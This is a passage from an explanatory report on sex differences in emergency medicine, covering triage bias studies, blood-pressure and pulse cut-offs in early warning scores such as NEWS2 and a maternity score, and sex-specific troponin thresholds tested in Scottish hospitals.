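The women and men in the records may have differed in other ways, such as how many had already taken painkillers at home or declined them at the hospital. Guzikevits and colleagues avoided this problem by giving 109 nurses a written case of back pain in which only the patient's sex varied. The patient always rated the pain at 9 out of 10, but the nurses judged the woman's pain to be less intense than the man's, so they must have discounted her rating more heavily.

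That experiment measured nurses' estimates of pain. The result makes it more plausible that the records show undertreatment, but it does not measure how many women received too little pain relief or a less urgent triage level.

Guzikevits and colleagues think that staff believe women exaggerate their pain. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management*, a 2026 review of 21 articles, gives this some support. It found that health workers were more likely to see women's pain as exaggerated, emotional in origin or less urgent, especially when the pain was acute and had no evidence of a physical cause. Triage nurses usually have to decide before anyone has looked for such evidence. One study in the review found the opposite, with health workers regarding women as credible when they reported more pain.

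Schulman and colleagues had asked doctors a similar question in the 1990s. The doctors rated how likely each patient was to overreport symptoms, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average ratings were 2.05 for white women, 2.04 for white men, 1.84 for Black women and 1.79 for Black men. These doctors either did not expect women to exaggerate more than men or were unwilling to say so. They were also judging chest pain in someone they had watched speak, so they may have relied less on stereotypes than people reading a few lines of text about back pain.

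Female staff also appear to show the tendency. *Science* reports that the result of the nurse experiment held for both male and female nurses, although a sample of 109 nurses could reveal only a large difference between them. In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested language models trained on French triage records and found a larger gap with female nurses than with male nurses.

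### Implicit bias or an estimate of risk

A vignette experiment can show that a patient's sex changed a decision, but not why. The cause could be implicit bias, or a deliberate estimate of base rates, meaning how common a disease is in each group before anyone considers the individual's symptoms. For example, a nurse may give a man priority because they know that chest pain is more often caused by a heart attack in men.

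Base rates alone could produce a gap like the French one. Suppose nurses estimate the imaginary patient's risk of death or a serious heart problem at roughly the Western Australian averages, 9% for a man and 4% for a woman. A nurse who treats any risk above 2% as an emergency will put both in level 2, and a nurse who sets the limit at 6% will put only the man there. If 13% of nurses had a limit between 4% and 9%, the gap would be 13 points without any of them misjudging the risk. Such a limit may still be unsafe, because it leaves a woman with a 4% risk waiting.

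Some health workers seem to reason this way and will say so. In *Gender and age bias in triage decisions* (2000), emergency nurses in four focus groups admitted that a heart attack was not the first diagnosis they considered for middle-aged women. Because the nurses could describe this expectation to a researcher, it was not implicit, although it could still do harm. Medical Xpress's *Study reveals gender and race disparities in ACS pretest probabilities* (2017) reports research in which emergency doctors estimated a lower risk of acute coronary syndrome for women with chest pain than for men. An objective calculation also put the women's risk lower.

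Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by asking participants how likely the disease is. If participants give the same probability for the woman and the man but still treat them differently, the base rate of the disease can't be the reason. Daugherty, Blair and colleagues did this and also measured implicit bias in *Implicit Gender Bias and the Use of Cardiovascular Tests Among Cardiologists* (2017).

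The researchers used the Implicit Association Test, in which a person sorts words or pictures into categories as quickly as possible. If someone is faster when "male" and "risk-taking" share a key than when "female" and "risk-taking" do, the difference in speed counts as an implicit association. The 503 cardiologists who responded took one version about risk-taking and another about strength, and most associated both qualities more with men. They then read about a patient with chest pain, whose sex the researchers assigned at random, and later learned that the patient's treadmill test was abnormal.

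The cardiologists rated coronary disease as about equally likely in women and men. However, they differed on which tests would be useful:

| Test rated as highly useful | Male patient | Female patient |
|---|---|---|
| Angiography, before the treadmill result | 19.7% | 9.8% |
| Angiography, after the abnormal result | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| A further stress test, after the abnormal result | 24.3% | 32.8% |

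The gap in angiography was larger among cardiologists with a stronger implicit association between men and risk-taking, but the gap in further stress tests did not vary with implicit bias.

This is evidence that implicit bias plays some part, since a lower estimate of the chance of disease cannot explain the difference. The evidence is weaker than the random assignment might suggest, because the researchers could randomise the patient's sex but not the cardiologists' bias, and cardiologists with a stronger association may also have differed in age or training. Only 9.3% of the eligible cardiologists responded. With two association tests and several decisions to compare, one link could have appeared by chance, so another team would need to repeat the result. Cardiologists may also have preferred a less invasive test for a woman for reasons unrelated to her chance of having the disease.

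Schulman and colleagues also asked doctors to estimate the probability of coronary disease. Before seeing the stress test result, doctors put it at 64% for women and 69% for men. Afterwards, they put it at 86% and 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors still referred Black women less often, and adjusting for the estimates did not remove the gap, so base rates are a poor explanation for that result. The researchers considered subconscious bias more likely than overt prejudice, but they did not measure either.

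A triage experiment could separate the explanations more directly by using a disease that is more common in women, such as bleeding around the brain. Most of the Californian patients with this condition were women. Nurses who rely on accurate base rates would give a woman with a sudden, severe headache at least as urgent a level as an otherwise identical man, while nurses who generally take women less seriously would give her a less urgent one. Chest pain can't separate the explanations because both predict lower priority for the woman.

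Testing staff under time pressure would be less decisive. *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals* (Meidert, Dönnges and colleagues, 2023), a review of 81 studies, includes an experiment by Stepanikova in which 81 doctors showed more racial bias in diagnosis and referral when they were hurried. That result fits implicit bias, but hurried doctors might also rely more on a conscious rule of thumb about who usually has the disease.

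### Association tests, decisions and null results

Meidert and colleagues found 20 studies that combined a test of implicit bias with vignettes. All 20 found implicit bias, but in seven of them the participants made the same decisions for both groups of patients. Oliver and colleagues, for instance, tested 543 doctors and found a moderate implicit bias against Black people but no racial difference in the treatment the doctors chose.

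The other 13 studies found both implicit bias and some difference in decisions, but this does not establish that one caused the other. If nearly everyone in a study shows implicit bias, both findings can appear even when bias scores don't predict decisions. Better evidence of a link would be more unequal decisions among participants with stronger bias, which Daugherty's study of cardiologists found for angiography but not for stress tests.

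Studies closer to real practice have also had mixed results, although they concern race. Blair and colleagues tested 210 health workers and found that implicit bias did not predict differences in treatment in their patients' medical records, but Black patients rated their care lower when it came from workers with stronger bias. In a later experiment by Fiscella and colleagues, 90 doctors saw actors posing as patients. Doctors with stronger bias prescribed opioids less often to Black patients, and those with weaker bias prescribed them less often to white patients. On this evidence, a nurse's score on an association test is a poor guide to how that nurse will triage women.

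There is much less research on sex. Daugherty's study was the only one of the review's 11 studies of gender bias to include an implicit test. Meidert and colleagues count nine of the 11 as showing unconscious bias against women, but in the eight besides Daugherty's, the only evidence was a difference in responses between vignettes, which a conscious estimate of risk could also produce. Centola and colleagues compared a Black woman with a white man, so the effects of sex and race cannot be separated in their result for 120 doctors. The gap disappeared when doctors could exchange information with colleagues before deciding.

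The remaining two studies found no effect of the patient's gender. Colón-Emeric and colleagues gave vignettes to 541 nurses and rehabilitation staff, and Dy and colleagues asked 113 doctors whether they would recommend surgery. Neither study concerned emergency triage, so they don't contradict the French result, but they are evidence against the idea that health workers rate women lower in every kind of decision. Journals may be less willing to publish experiments that find no difference. If so, nine out of 11 would overstate how common the effect is.

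## Blood pressure, pulse and early warning scores

Researchers who write vignettes give the imaginary woman and man the same pulse and blood pressure, but identical readings can mean different things in different patients. If a systolic pressure of 98 is ordinary for a healthy young woman but unusual for a healthy young man, a nurse who treats the two alike will probably be wrong about one of them.

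Guerra-Adames and colleagues suggested that clinicians judge women's vital signs against standards poorly adapted to women. Such standards could make women look healthier or sicker than they are, depending partly on where the cut-offs come from.

### How researchers choose a cut-off

One way to define an abnormal reading is to measure many well people and mark off the extremes. The 2.5th centile is the value that 2.5% of the group fall below, and another 2.5% are above the 97.5th. If a hospital calls readings outside these limits abnormal, it will flag 5% of well people by design. With separate centiles for each sex, it will flag 5% of well women and 5% of well men. But an unusual reading isn't necessarily dangerous, and flagging equal shares of women and men makes little sense if one sex is more likely to deteriorate.

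Another method is to ask experienced clinicians to agree on the numbers. The points in the most widely used early warning score were set this way, according to *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* (Candel, Nissen and colleagues, 2023).

Researchers can also follow patients and look for the reading at which their outcomes get worse. Candel, Duijzer and colleagues (2022), in *The association between vital signs and clinical outcomes in emergency department patients*, tried this with 101,416 visits to three Dutch emergency departments, after which 2,374 patients died in hospital. They found usable cut-offs for breathing rate (22 breaths a minute) and low temperature (about 35.5°C), but none for systolic pressure or pulse. The risk of death rose gradually as systolic pressure fell, and it was higher for slow and fast pulses. Any cut-off at 90 or 100 is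 therefore a compromise between false alarms and missed patients.

The result also depends on which outcome researchers choose. In the same Dutch data, deaths did not increase at any temperature between 35.5°C and 42°C. Hospital staff who wanted only to predict deaths could ignore fever, although it is often an early sign of an infection that needs treatment. Patients with a fever may have done well because staff noticed it and treated them quickly.

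### The points in the National Early Warning Score

The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) is the current version of a score that British hospitals use to spot adults who are getting worse. A nurse looks up each reading in a table and adds the points:

| Measurement | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
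| Breaths a minute | 8 or fewer | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 91 or less | 92–93 | 94–95 | 96 or more | | | |
| Systolic pressure | 90 or less | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | 220 or more |
| Pulse | 40 or less | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | 131 or more |
| Temperature (°C) | 35.0 or less | | 35.1–36.0 | 36.1–38.0 | 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | |

The nurse adds 2 points if the patient is on extra oxygen and 3 if she is newly confused or not fully alert. The nurse uses a separate oxygen scale for some patients with long-term breathing problems. A total of 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 or 6 medium risk, and 7 or more high risk.

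The 28-year-old with a possible ectopic pregnancy, described earlier, had a pulse of 120, a breathing rate of 22 and a systolic pressure of 92. Each of these earns 2 points, so she would score 6 if she was alert and her oxygen level was normal. An 80-year-old man with the same readings would also score 6, because neither age nor sex affects the points.

The score's designers considered including age. *One Score Fits All* (Maccauro, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that they left it out because it hardly improved the score's ability to separate patients who died from those who survived. But the designers had tested only whether a patient was over or under 65, which treats a 66-year-old and a 95-year-old as the same.

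### Low blood pressure in young women

Wong, Gerry and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-sectional centiles of blood pressure by age and sex*, collected the last blood pressure recorded before discharge for 75,342 adults at four Oxford hospitals. They excluded anyone who died in hospital or came back within a week, so nearly everyone included was well enough to be at home. At age 20, the median systolic pressure was 114 for women and 122 for men. It rose faster with age in women, and by 90 it was 135 for women and 132 for men.

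The shares with a low reading changed with age as well:

| Age | Women below 100 | Men below 100 | Women below 110 | Men below 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 9.7% | 2.3% | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| 41–50 | 6.5% | 2.2% | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| 61–70 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 13.1% |
| 81–90 | 2.6% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 14.5% |

Among patients in their twenties who were about to go home, women were four times as likely as men to have a systolic blood pressure below 100, which scores at least 2 points on NEWS. More than a third of the women in this group would have scored at least 1 point. Using the same cut-off for both sexes therefore produces more false alarms for young women than for young men. The difference disappears among people in their sixties, and men in their eighties have slightly more low readings than women of that age.

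Young women's lower pressure is probably not a result of being in hospital. *Blood pressure and cardiovascular risk in a contemporary cohort of young adults* reports a similar gap, with a median systolic pressure of 116 in women and 128 in men.

Suppose a young woman comes in with a kidney infection, a pulse of 112, a temperature of 38.5°C and a systolic pressure of 98. On NEWS2 she scores 2 for the pulse, 1 for the temperature and 2 for the pressure. Her total of 5 is the level at which hospitals typically ask for an urgent review. A young man with the same infection, pulse and temperature but a systolic pressure of 112 scores 3. If 98 is her usual pressure, her two extra points are unrelated to the infection. They may still affect how soon she gets antibiotics, because British sepsis guidance bases that timing on NEWS2 thresholds, according to Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning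 Score (NEWS)*.

A low reading is also weaker evidence of sepsis in a young woman than in a young man. If 40% of both young men and young women with sepsis had a systolic pressure below 100, such a reading would be about 17 times as common in men with sepsis as in well men, but only four times as common in women with sepsis as in well women. The real difference is probably smaller, since women start from a lower pressure and more of them are likely to fall below 100 when they become ill.

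Ignoring low blood pressure in young women would be risky. Only 1.0% of the Oxford women in their twenties had a systolic pressure below 90, so a reading that low is unusual in both sexes. The study also used pressures measured at the end of a hospital stay. Pain and fear tend to raise blood pressure, so readings below 100 may be less common among women who arrive at an emergency department but are not seriously ill. Because Wong and colleagues studied only patients who recovered, they could not test whether separate cut-offs for women and men would identify more of those who deteriorate.

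A shared cut-off can also miss a fall in pressure. If bleeding lowers everyone's systolic pressure by 20 mmHg, a typical 20-year-old woman drops from 114 to 94 and scores 2 points, while a typical man of that age drops from 122 to 102 and scores 1. A typical 90-year-old woman drops from 135 to 115 and scores 0, and a typical 90-year-old man also scores 0. In this example, NEWS is most sensitive to bleeding in young women and least sensitive in old people of either sex.

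Comparing patients with their own usual pressure might work better than any cut-off based on age or sex. *Risk stratification in emergency medicine*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden (Candel, 2024), reports that 220 of 300 older emergency patients had an earlier blood pressure in their records. Of 72 patients with a normal pressure on arrival, 15 had a pressure below their own baseline, and three of those 15 died. Three deaths are too few to settle the question, but the early warning score would have given none of the 15 any points for blood pressure.

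### High blood pressure and long-term risk

Studies of high blood pressure seem to show the opposite. Emond, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Older age and sex differences in the proportion of vital signs flagged*, analysed readings from 123,420 people at a Montreal hospital. They included outpatients, and for inpatients they used the last readings before discharge. Everyone was at least 45, so the study does not cover the age group in which Oxford's women and men differed most.

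Among people aged 45 to 54, 13.3% of women and 20.3% of men had a systolic pressure above 140, a common definition of high blood pressure. At 85 and over, the figures were 39.8% for women and 34.8% for men. A single cut-off therefore flags a smaller share of women than men in middle age and a larger share in old age. About 1% or less of every group had a reading below 90.

Flagging fewer middle-aged women would be a mistake if women's blood vessels are damaged at lower pressures than men's. Ji, Niiranen and colleagues found some evidence that they are in *Sex Differences in Blood Pressure Associations With Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2021). They followed 27,542 Americans without cardiovascular disease for an average of 28 years, and 7,424 developed it. Women with a systolic pressure of 100 to 109 mmHg had 1.25 times the risk of cardiovascular disease of women below 100. Men's risk did not clearly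 rise until 130 to 139, where it was 1.26 times that of men below 100.

The paper also states that the heart attack risk for women at 110 to 119 was comparable to the risk for men at 160 or above. Ji and colleagues compared each group with people of the same sex whose pressure was below 100. The increases in risk were similar, but the starting points were different, so these women were not necessarily having heart attacks as often as the men.

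*Sex Differences in Blood Pressure and Cardiovascular Disease in the UK Biobank* (Kelly, Harris and colleagues, 2025) compares cardiovascular risk in women and men using data on 420,649 people. Women's risk was lowest at a systolic pressure of 100 to 104 mmHg, with 15.6 heart attacks, strokes or related events per 10,000 women a year. Men's risk was lowest at 110 to 114 mmHg, with 47.2 events per 10,000 men a year. Relative risk rose somewhat faster with pressure in women, but men had a higher event rate at every pressure level. Women's event rate reached that of the lowest-risk men only at a systolic pressure of about 170 mmHg.

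Relative and absolute risk can easily differ like this when the starting rates differ. Doubling women's lowest rate would add about 16 events per 10,000 people a year, while raising men's lowest rate by half would add about 24. Kelly and colleagues conclude that their results don't support a lower definition of high blood pressure for women. That seems right if the aim is to prevent as many heart attacks and strokes as possible, although the study's volunteers were mostly white and better off than average.

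Even the sex difference in relative risk is uncertain. *Sex-specific Mendelian randomisation to assess the causality of sex differences* cites a meta-analysis of 124 studies with nearly 1.2 million participants. The meta-analysis found no such difference: each 10 mmHg rise in systolic pressure was associated with about a 25% higher risk of stroke and a 15% higher risk of ischaemic heart disease in both women and men.

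All these studies count illness over years or decades, whereas a triage nurse is concerned with the next few hours. A woman of 50 with a systolic pressure of 135 might benefit from seeing her own doctor, but that reading is no reason to see her before other emergency patients. NEWS gives no points for high systolic pressure below 220.

Using the same blood pressure cut-off for both sexes can therefore be wrong for women in either direction. At triage, it makes healthy young women look more ill than they are, though the difference between the sexes shrinks or reverses in old age. In a clinic, it may lead doctors to underestimate the long-term risk to some middle-aged women, but the evidence is disputed. These results do not fit the general claim that vital-sign standards put women at a disadvantage.

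### Pulse and temperature

Women's pulses are usually a little faster than men's, but in Montreal the difference was mostly at the slow end. Among people aged 65 to 74, the slowest 2.5% of women had a pulse below 56 beats per minute, and the slowest 2.5% of men below 53. The fastest 2.5% of women had a pulse above 107, and the fastest 2.5% of men above 106.

The ESI's danger-zone pulse limit of 100 would flag similar shares of healthy women and men over 45. At 45 to 54, the 95th centile was 103 for both sexes. At 85 and over, it was 100 for women and 98 for men, so the limit might flag slightly more women than men at that age. These figures don't rule out a larger difference among younger adults.

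Pulse is also an unreliable sign of low blood pressure in both sexes. Candel reports no clinically relevant association between systolic pressure and pulse in emergency patients of any age group. A patient in shock may have a normal pulse, although people often assume that the pulse speeds up when blood pressure drops. This matters on the ESI because its danger-zone values for adults include pulse but not blood pressure.

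Temperature differed even less between women and men. In Montreal, the highest 2.5% of readings began at 37.2°C or 37.3°C for both sexes in every age group. At most 0.3% of any group had a temperature above 37.8°C, a common definition of fever. Emond and colleagues suggest that this limit may be too high, particularly for older people, who often have less fever when ill. NEWS gives its first point for fever at 38.1°C, so an older patient with an infection and a temperature of 37.7°C gets no points for temperature. That could delay care for older women and men alike.

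### What changes when a score includes sex

The International Early Warning Score is a version of NEWS that accounts for age and sex. Candel and colleagues developed it from data on 95,553 patients in three Dutch emergency departments. They kept the ranges of readings close to those in NEWS, but used a statistical model of deaths in hospital to set the points for each range. Age adds points after 40, up to 7 for someone in their nineties. Fever no longer adds points, which fits the Dutch finding that deaths did not rise with high temperatures.

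Men also receive extra points, so a woman scores lower than a man of the same age with identical readings. The score adds these points because men in these emergency departments were more likely to die, as the comparison of Dutch triage categories also found.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a score ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, counting ties as half. The AUC was about 0.82 for NEWS and 0.89 for the new score. In a test on 14,809 patients from two Danish hospitals, it was 0.82 for NEWS and 0.87 for the new score.

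Almost none of this improvement came from including sex. Candel and colleagues compared a version with age alone to one with age and sex, and found that adding sex did not affect the ranking. In an earlier analysis, summarised in Candel's thesis, the team combined only age with the ordinary NEWS total. This raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.86 in the Danish data, almost as high as the new score's 0.87.

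Results within age groups also show how much age matters:

| Age of Danish patients | AUC for NEWS | AUC for the International Early Warning Score |
|---|---|---|
| 18–65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 66–80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Over 80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| All ages | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The gain was smaller within every age group than across all patients, and absent among people over 80. Much of the overall gain came from ranking older patients above younger ones.

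The researchers included sex because it improved calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and what happened. A score can rank patients well and still be wrong about how likely they are to die. Suppose a score predicts a 5% risk of death for a group that is half women and half men. If the men's odds of dying are 1.34 times the women's, as in the earlier Dutch study, the true risks are about 4.3% for the women and 5.7% for the men. Giving men extra points corrects both predictions, but changes the ranking only of women and men whose scores were already close. The main results report calibration for three age groups but not by sex, so they don't show how well this correction works for women and men.

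It is less clear whether triage staff should use the correction. A hospital that wants accurate predictions of death has good reason to include sex, since a model that leaves it out will overestimate the risk for women on average. But a patient with a higher risk of death doesn't necessarily need to be seen sooner. The score gives a healthy 85-year-old with a sprained wrist 6 points for age alone, for example. Similarly, if men die more often because more of them have advanced heart or lung disease, seeing them ten minutes earlier may not help, while a woman with a treatable infection may benefit a great deal.

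These sex-specific corrections would make women's triage less urgent relative to men's. Allowing for young women's lower normal blood pressure would reduce their scores, and allowing for men's higher death rate would widen the gap between the sexes further. Both corrections could be accurate on average and still endanger a woman whose illness staff had already underestimated for another reason.

In *Adding age and sex to improve adverse outcome prediction in suspected infection*, Turgman, Boelens and colleagues (2026) tested a version of NEWS that includes age and sex. They used 8,576 emergency visits in Amsterdam and 93,077 in Boston, all by patients with a suspected infection, and defined a bad outcome as death within 30 days or admission to intensive care.

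The AUC rose from 0.69 with ordinary NEWS to 0.71 with the modified version in Amsterdam, and from 0.68 to 0.75 in Boston. The researchers fairly describe the improvement as modest. At the cut-off that worked best in Amsterdam, the modified score wrongly flagged 35% of the patients without a bad outcome and caught 67% of those with one, so a hospital that relied on it alone would miss about a third of the patients with bad outcomes.

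The main results do not separate the effect of age from that of sex, so they cannot show that sex made any difference. Only 2,232 of the 8,576 Amsterdam visits had every measurement used in the score, and the researchers estimated the missing values for the rest. The improvement remained when they used only the complete records.

### Pregnancy and the maternity score

Pregnancy is the clearest example of adult cut-offs that don't fit. During a normal pregnancy the pulse rises, while temperature and oxygen saturation fall slightly. Blood pressure also changes, especially in the later months. Hospitals have therefore long used separate maternity scores, but most were based on expert opinion, and the United Kingdom had many different ones.

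Gerry, Bedford and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a national maternity early warning score*, built a new score from pregnant women's readings. The data came from a study that followed 1,041 women in Oxford, Newcastle and London, most of them healthy before pregnancy, with measurements every four to six weeks during pregnancy and for two weeks after the birth. The scoring thresholds are the centiles at 34 weeks of pregnancy. A reading below the 5th or above the 95th centile scores 1 point, and one below the 1st or above the 99th scores 2. For oxygen saturation, only low values score points. Staff should call a doctor if the total is 2 or more.

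Consider a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant and comes to an emergency department with a pulse of 105, a systolic pressure of 146 and a temperature of 37.7°C. Her other readings are normal on both scores:

| Reading | Range in NEWS | NEWS points | Range in the maternity score | Maternity points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse 105 | 91–110 | 1 | 71–112 | 0 |
| Systolic pressure 146 | 111–219 | 0 | 145 or more | 2 |
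| Temperature 37.7°C | 36.1–38.0 | 0 | 37.6 or more | 2 |
| Total | | 1 | | 4 |

On NEWS, she is low risk with a slightly fast pulse. On the maternity score, her pulse is normal, but her blood pressure and temperature are both in the most extreme category. High blood pressure this late in pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a disorder that can cause seizures and strokes, and her temperature may mean an infection. The experts who advised on the maternity score recommended involving a doctor at this level and repeating the readings within 30 minutes.

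A nurse using the ESI's general adult limits would also react to her pulse, because it is above 100, and might move her up to level 2. But her pulse is the only one of the three readings that is normal at this stage of pregnancy. If it were 95, those limits would give the nurse no reason to move her up, although her blood pressure and temperature would be just as worrying. This is why the Emergency Nurses Association's separate blood pressure limits for pregnant and postpartum patients matter.

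The adult score, NEWS, can also produce false alarms in pregnancy. A systolic pressure of 105 scores 1 point on NEWS but none on the maternity score. The choice of score may hardly matter for a patient who is obviously ill. The 28-year-old with the possible ectopic pregnancy scores 6 on both, which warrants an urgent response. On the maternity score, she gets 1 point each for her pulse and breathing rate, 2 for her systolic pressure, and 2 for her diastolic pressure of 50, which NEWS does not count.

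The limits change again after the birth, when the pulse slows. If staff kept using the pregnancy limits, 30% of the sets of readings from these mostly healthy women would reach 2 points, and nearly all the pulse alerts would be for a pulse that seemed too slow. Gerry and colleagues therefore lowered the normal pulse range from 71–112 to 58–98 for new mothers, which cut that share to 18%. If the woman in the example had the same readings a week after giving birth, her pulse would score 1 point, her total would be 5, and staff would repeat her readings every 15 minutes. To know which table applies, an emergency nurse has to ask whether a woman has recently given birth.

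The new score produces fewer false alarms than two older ones. Between 18 and 40 weeks of pregnancy, 18% of readings reached the level for calling a doctor, compared with 32% on the Scottish score and 38% on the Irish one. Staff are more likely to respond to each alarm when there are fewer. But a score can also reduce alarms by missing sick patients, and too few women in the study became seriously ill to check for that. About 85% of the women studied were white, so the centiles may fit other women less well.

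More tables also create more chances for error. The published worked example for the maternity score gives 1 point for a temperature of 34.7°C, but the table beside it gives 2. A computer could choose the right table and add the points, provided someone has recorded that the patient is pregnant or has just given birth.

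## Separate troponin thresholds for women and men

Troponin is a protein in heart muscle that leaks into the blood when the muscle is damaged. Emergency staff measure it in patients who may be having a heart attack, but usually after triage, too late to affect the level the nurse assigns. It is still a clear example of a diagnostic standard that suited women badly. Laboratories introduced a separate limit for women, and researchers then tested the change in a trial of nearly 50,000 patients.

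### The 99th-percentile rule

Laboratories set the troponin limit by measuring healthy people, much as some researchers do for vital signs. The limit is the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of the healthy group exceed. Most blood tests use the 97.5th, but Mills and colleagues explain that troponin's limit is stricter because many conditions besides heart attacks raise it. Researchers can't choose the limit by how well it detects heart attacks, because the diagnosis itself requires a raised troponin.

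A reading above the limit means heart injury, whatever the cause. To diagnose a heart attack, doctors also need a rise or fall in troponin between readings and evidence that the heart was short of blood, such as chest pain or changes on the electrocardiogram.

Abbott used 4,590 samples from healthy women and men to set a limit of 26 nanograms per litre (ng/L) for one of its sensitive troponin tests. Calculating the limit separately for each sex gives 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men. The single limit therefore flags fewer than 1% of healthy women and more than 1% of healthy men. If a woman's troponin rises to 20 ng/L during a heart attack, a laboratory using the single limit will report it as normal, even though very few healthy women have a reading that high.

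Favaro (2026) reports in *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms* that the troponin limit was based on data from men. That isn't quite right for this test, or for Roche's main rival test, whose limit came from a group that was half women. The manufacturers pooled women's and men's readings, and men's higher values raised the shared limit.

Women have lower troponin values, probably mainly because their hearts are smaller. A heart attack that damages the same share of a smaller heart would probably also release less troponin. *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* (Romiti, Cangemi and colleagues, 2019) lists other possible reasons, including a protective effect of oestrogen, but concludes that nobody has fully explained the difference. It also describes a study in which the limit fell each time the researchers applied a stricter definition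 of "healthy".

Age affects troponin as much as sex does, according to Mills and colleagues. Among patients with a possible heart attack, one in three of those over 75 has a raised reading, compared with one in 20 of those under 50. No manufacturer has sought approval for limits that vary with age, so the same limit applies to a woman of 30 and a woman of 85.

### Twice as many diagnoses in Edinburgh

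In 2012 the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh used an older troponin test with a threshold of 50 ng/L for both women and men, which the hospital had chosen because the test gave inconsistent results at lower concentrations. For *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (2015), Shah, Griffiths and colleagues ran both this test and Abbott's more sensitive one on 1,126 consecutive patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome.

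The doctors treating these patients saw only the older result. Two cardiologists later reviewed the files and decided who had had a type 1 heart attack, the kind that starts in a coronary artery, first using the older result and then using the new one:

| Test and limit | Women diagnosed (of 504) | Men diagnosed (of 622) |
|---|---|---|
| Older test, 50 ng/L for everyone | 55 (11%) | 117 (19%) |
| Sensitive test, 26 ng/L for everyone | 80 (16%) | 142 (23%) |
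| Sensitive test, 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men | 111 (22%) | 131 (21%) |

Diagnoses doubled in women, but separate limits account for only about half of the increase. The sensitive test with a single limit would have added 25 diagnoses in women, and lowering the limit to 16 added another 31. In men, the sensitive test added 25 diagnoses and the higher limit then removed 11.

Within a year, 14 of the 56 newly identified women (25%) had died or had another heart attack. This was about the same share as among women whose heart attacks the older test had detected (24%), and far more than among women without a heart attack (4%). After adjustment for age, kidney function and diabetes, their odds were still six times those of women without a heart attack. Among women with a reading between 17 and 26, whom the single limit would have missed, 23% died or had another heart attack within a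 year.

Doctors had referred only 11 of the 56 to a cardiologist. One had an angiogram and none had a stent. The study gives good evidence that the older limit missed women at high risk, but it can't show that a diagnosis would have helped them. The cardiologists had to judge nearly all of these cases without images of the arteries, so some of the women may not have had a type 1 heart attack.

The troponin threshold also affects triage studies that start from patients with a confirmed heart attack. If a hospital used a limit like Edinburgh's, its figures would omit about half of the women who met the newer criteria.

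### The trial in ten Scottish hospitals

Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, report what happened when ten Scottish hospitals switched to the sensitive test and separate limits. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital eventually makes the change but chance decides when:

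| | First period | Middle period | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early hospitals | Older test | New test | New test |
| Late hospitals | Older test | Older test | New test |

In the middle period, some hospitals used the new test while others still used the old one. This helps to separate the effect of the test from any other improvement in heart care, which a simple comparison of the years before and after could not do. The researchers randomised whole hospitals because doctors might have made dangerous mistakes if patients on the same ward had results from different tests with different limits.

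Laboratories ran both tests on every patient throughout, but doctors saw only the results of the test in use at their hospital. So the researchers could identify patients in the earlier phase whose troponin levels were above the new limits without their doctors knowing, and compare them with similar patients in the later phase.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,562 | 25,720 |
| Heart injury on the older test | 3,521 (16%) | 5,068 (20%) |
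| Heart injury on the new test with separate limits | 4,991 (22%) | 5,369 (21%) |
| Increase in detected injury | 42% | 6% |
| Procedure to restore blood flow, before and after the switch | 10%, then 15% | 26%, then 34% |
| Heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year, before and after | 18%, then 17% | 18%, then 15% |

The last two rows cover only patients above the new limits. Among the women in this group, the adjusted rate of heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths was 1.11 times as high after the switch as before it (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33). The trial therefore found no improvement for these women, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

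The 42% increase in women with detected injury reflects both a better test and a separate limit for women. The older test had a limit of 40 ng/L at seven of the hospitals and 50 ng/L at the other three. Of the 1,470 additional women, 569 had a reading above 26 ng/L, the single limit for the new test. The other 901 were detected only because of the lower limit for women. By that count, the new test with a single limit would have raised detected injury in women by about 16%, and the separate limit raised that higher total by another 22%.

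The 42% increase includes many women whose heart damage was not caused by a heart attack. A panel of doctors agreed on a diagnosis for 1,270 of the additional women. About 32% had a type 1 heart attack and 15% a type 2, in which another illness deprives the heart of oxygen. The other 53% had heart damage from causes other than a shortage of blood, such as inflammation of the heart muscle or heart failure. The number of women with a type 1 heart attack rose by 25%.

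Of the additional women identified by the new limits, 13% had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 2% of women below the limit. The rates for men were almost the same, at 14% and 3%. This supports separate limits for women and men, because a reading just above 16 in a woman seems to carry about as much risk as one just above 34 in a man.

### Why women did no better

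One explanation is that doctors did too little with the new information. After the switch, 15% of women with heart injury had a stent or bypass surgery, compared with 34% of men. Doctors newly prescribed a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to 16% of the women and 26% of the men. Hayes, commenting on the trial in TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, argues that finding people at higher risk achieves little unless doctors then work out why they are at risk or act to lower that risk.

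The share of patients who had an angiogram rose by eight points in both sexes, from 18% to 26% among women and from 38% to 46% among men. The new test had identified few additional men, so much of the increase in both sexes probably had a cause other than the new results. For example, more of the patients in the later phase had ST-segment elevation and so needed immediate treatment.

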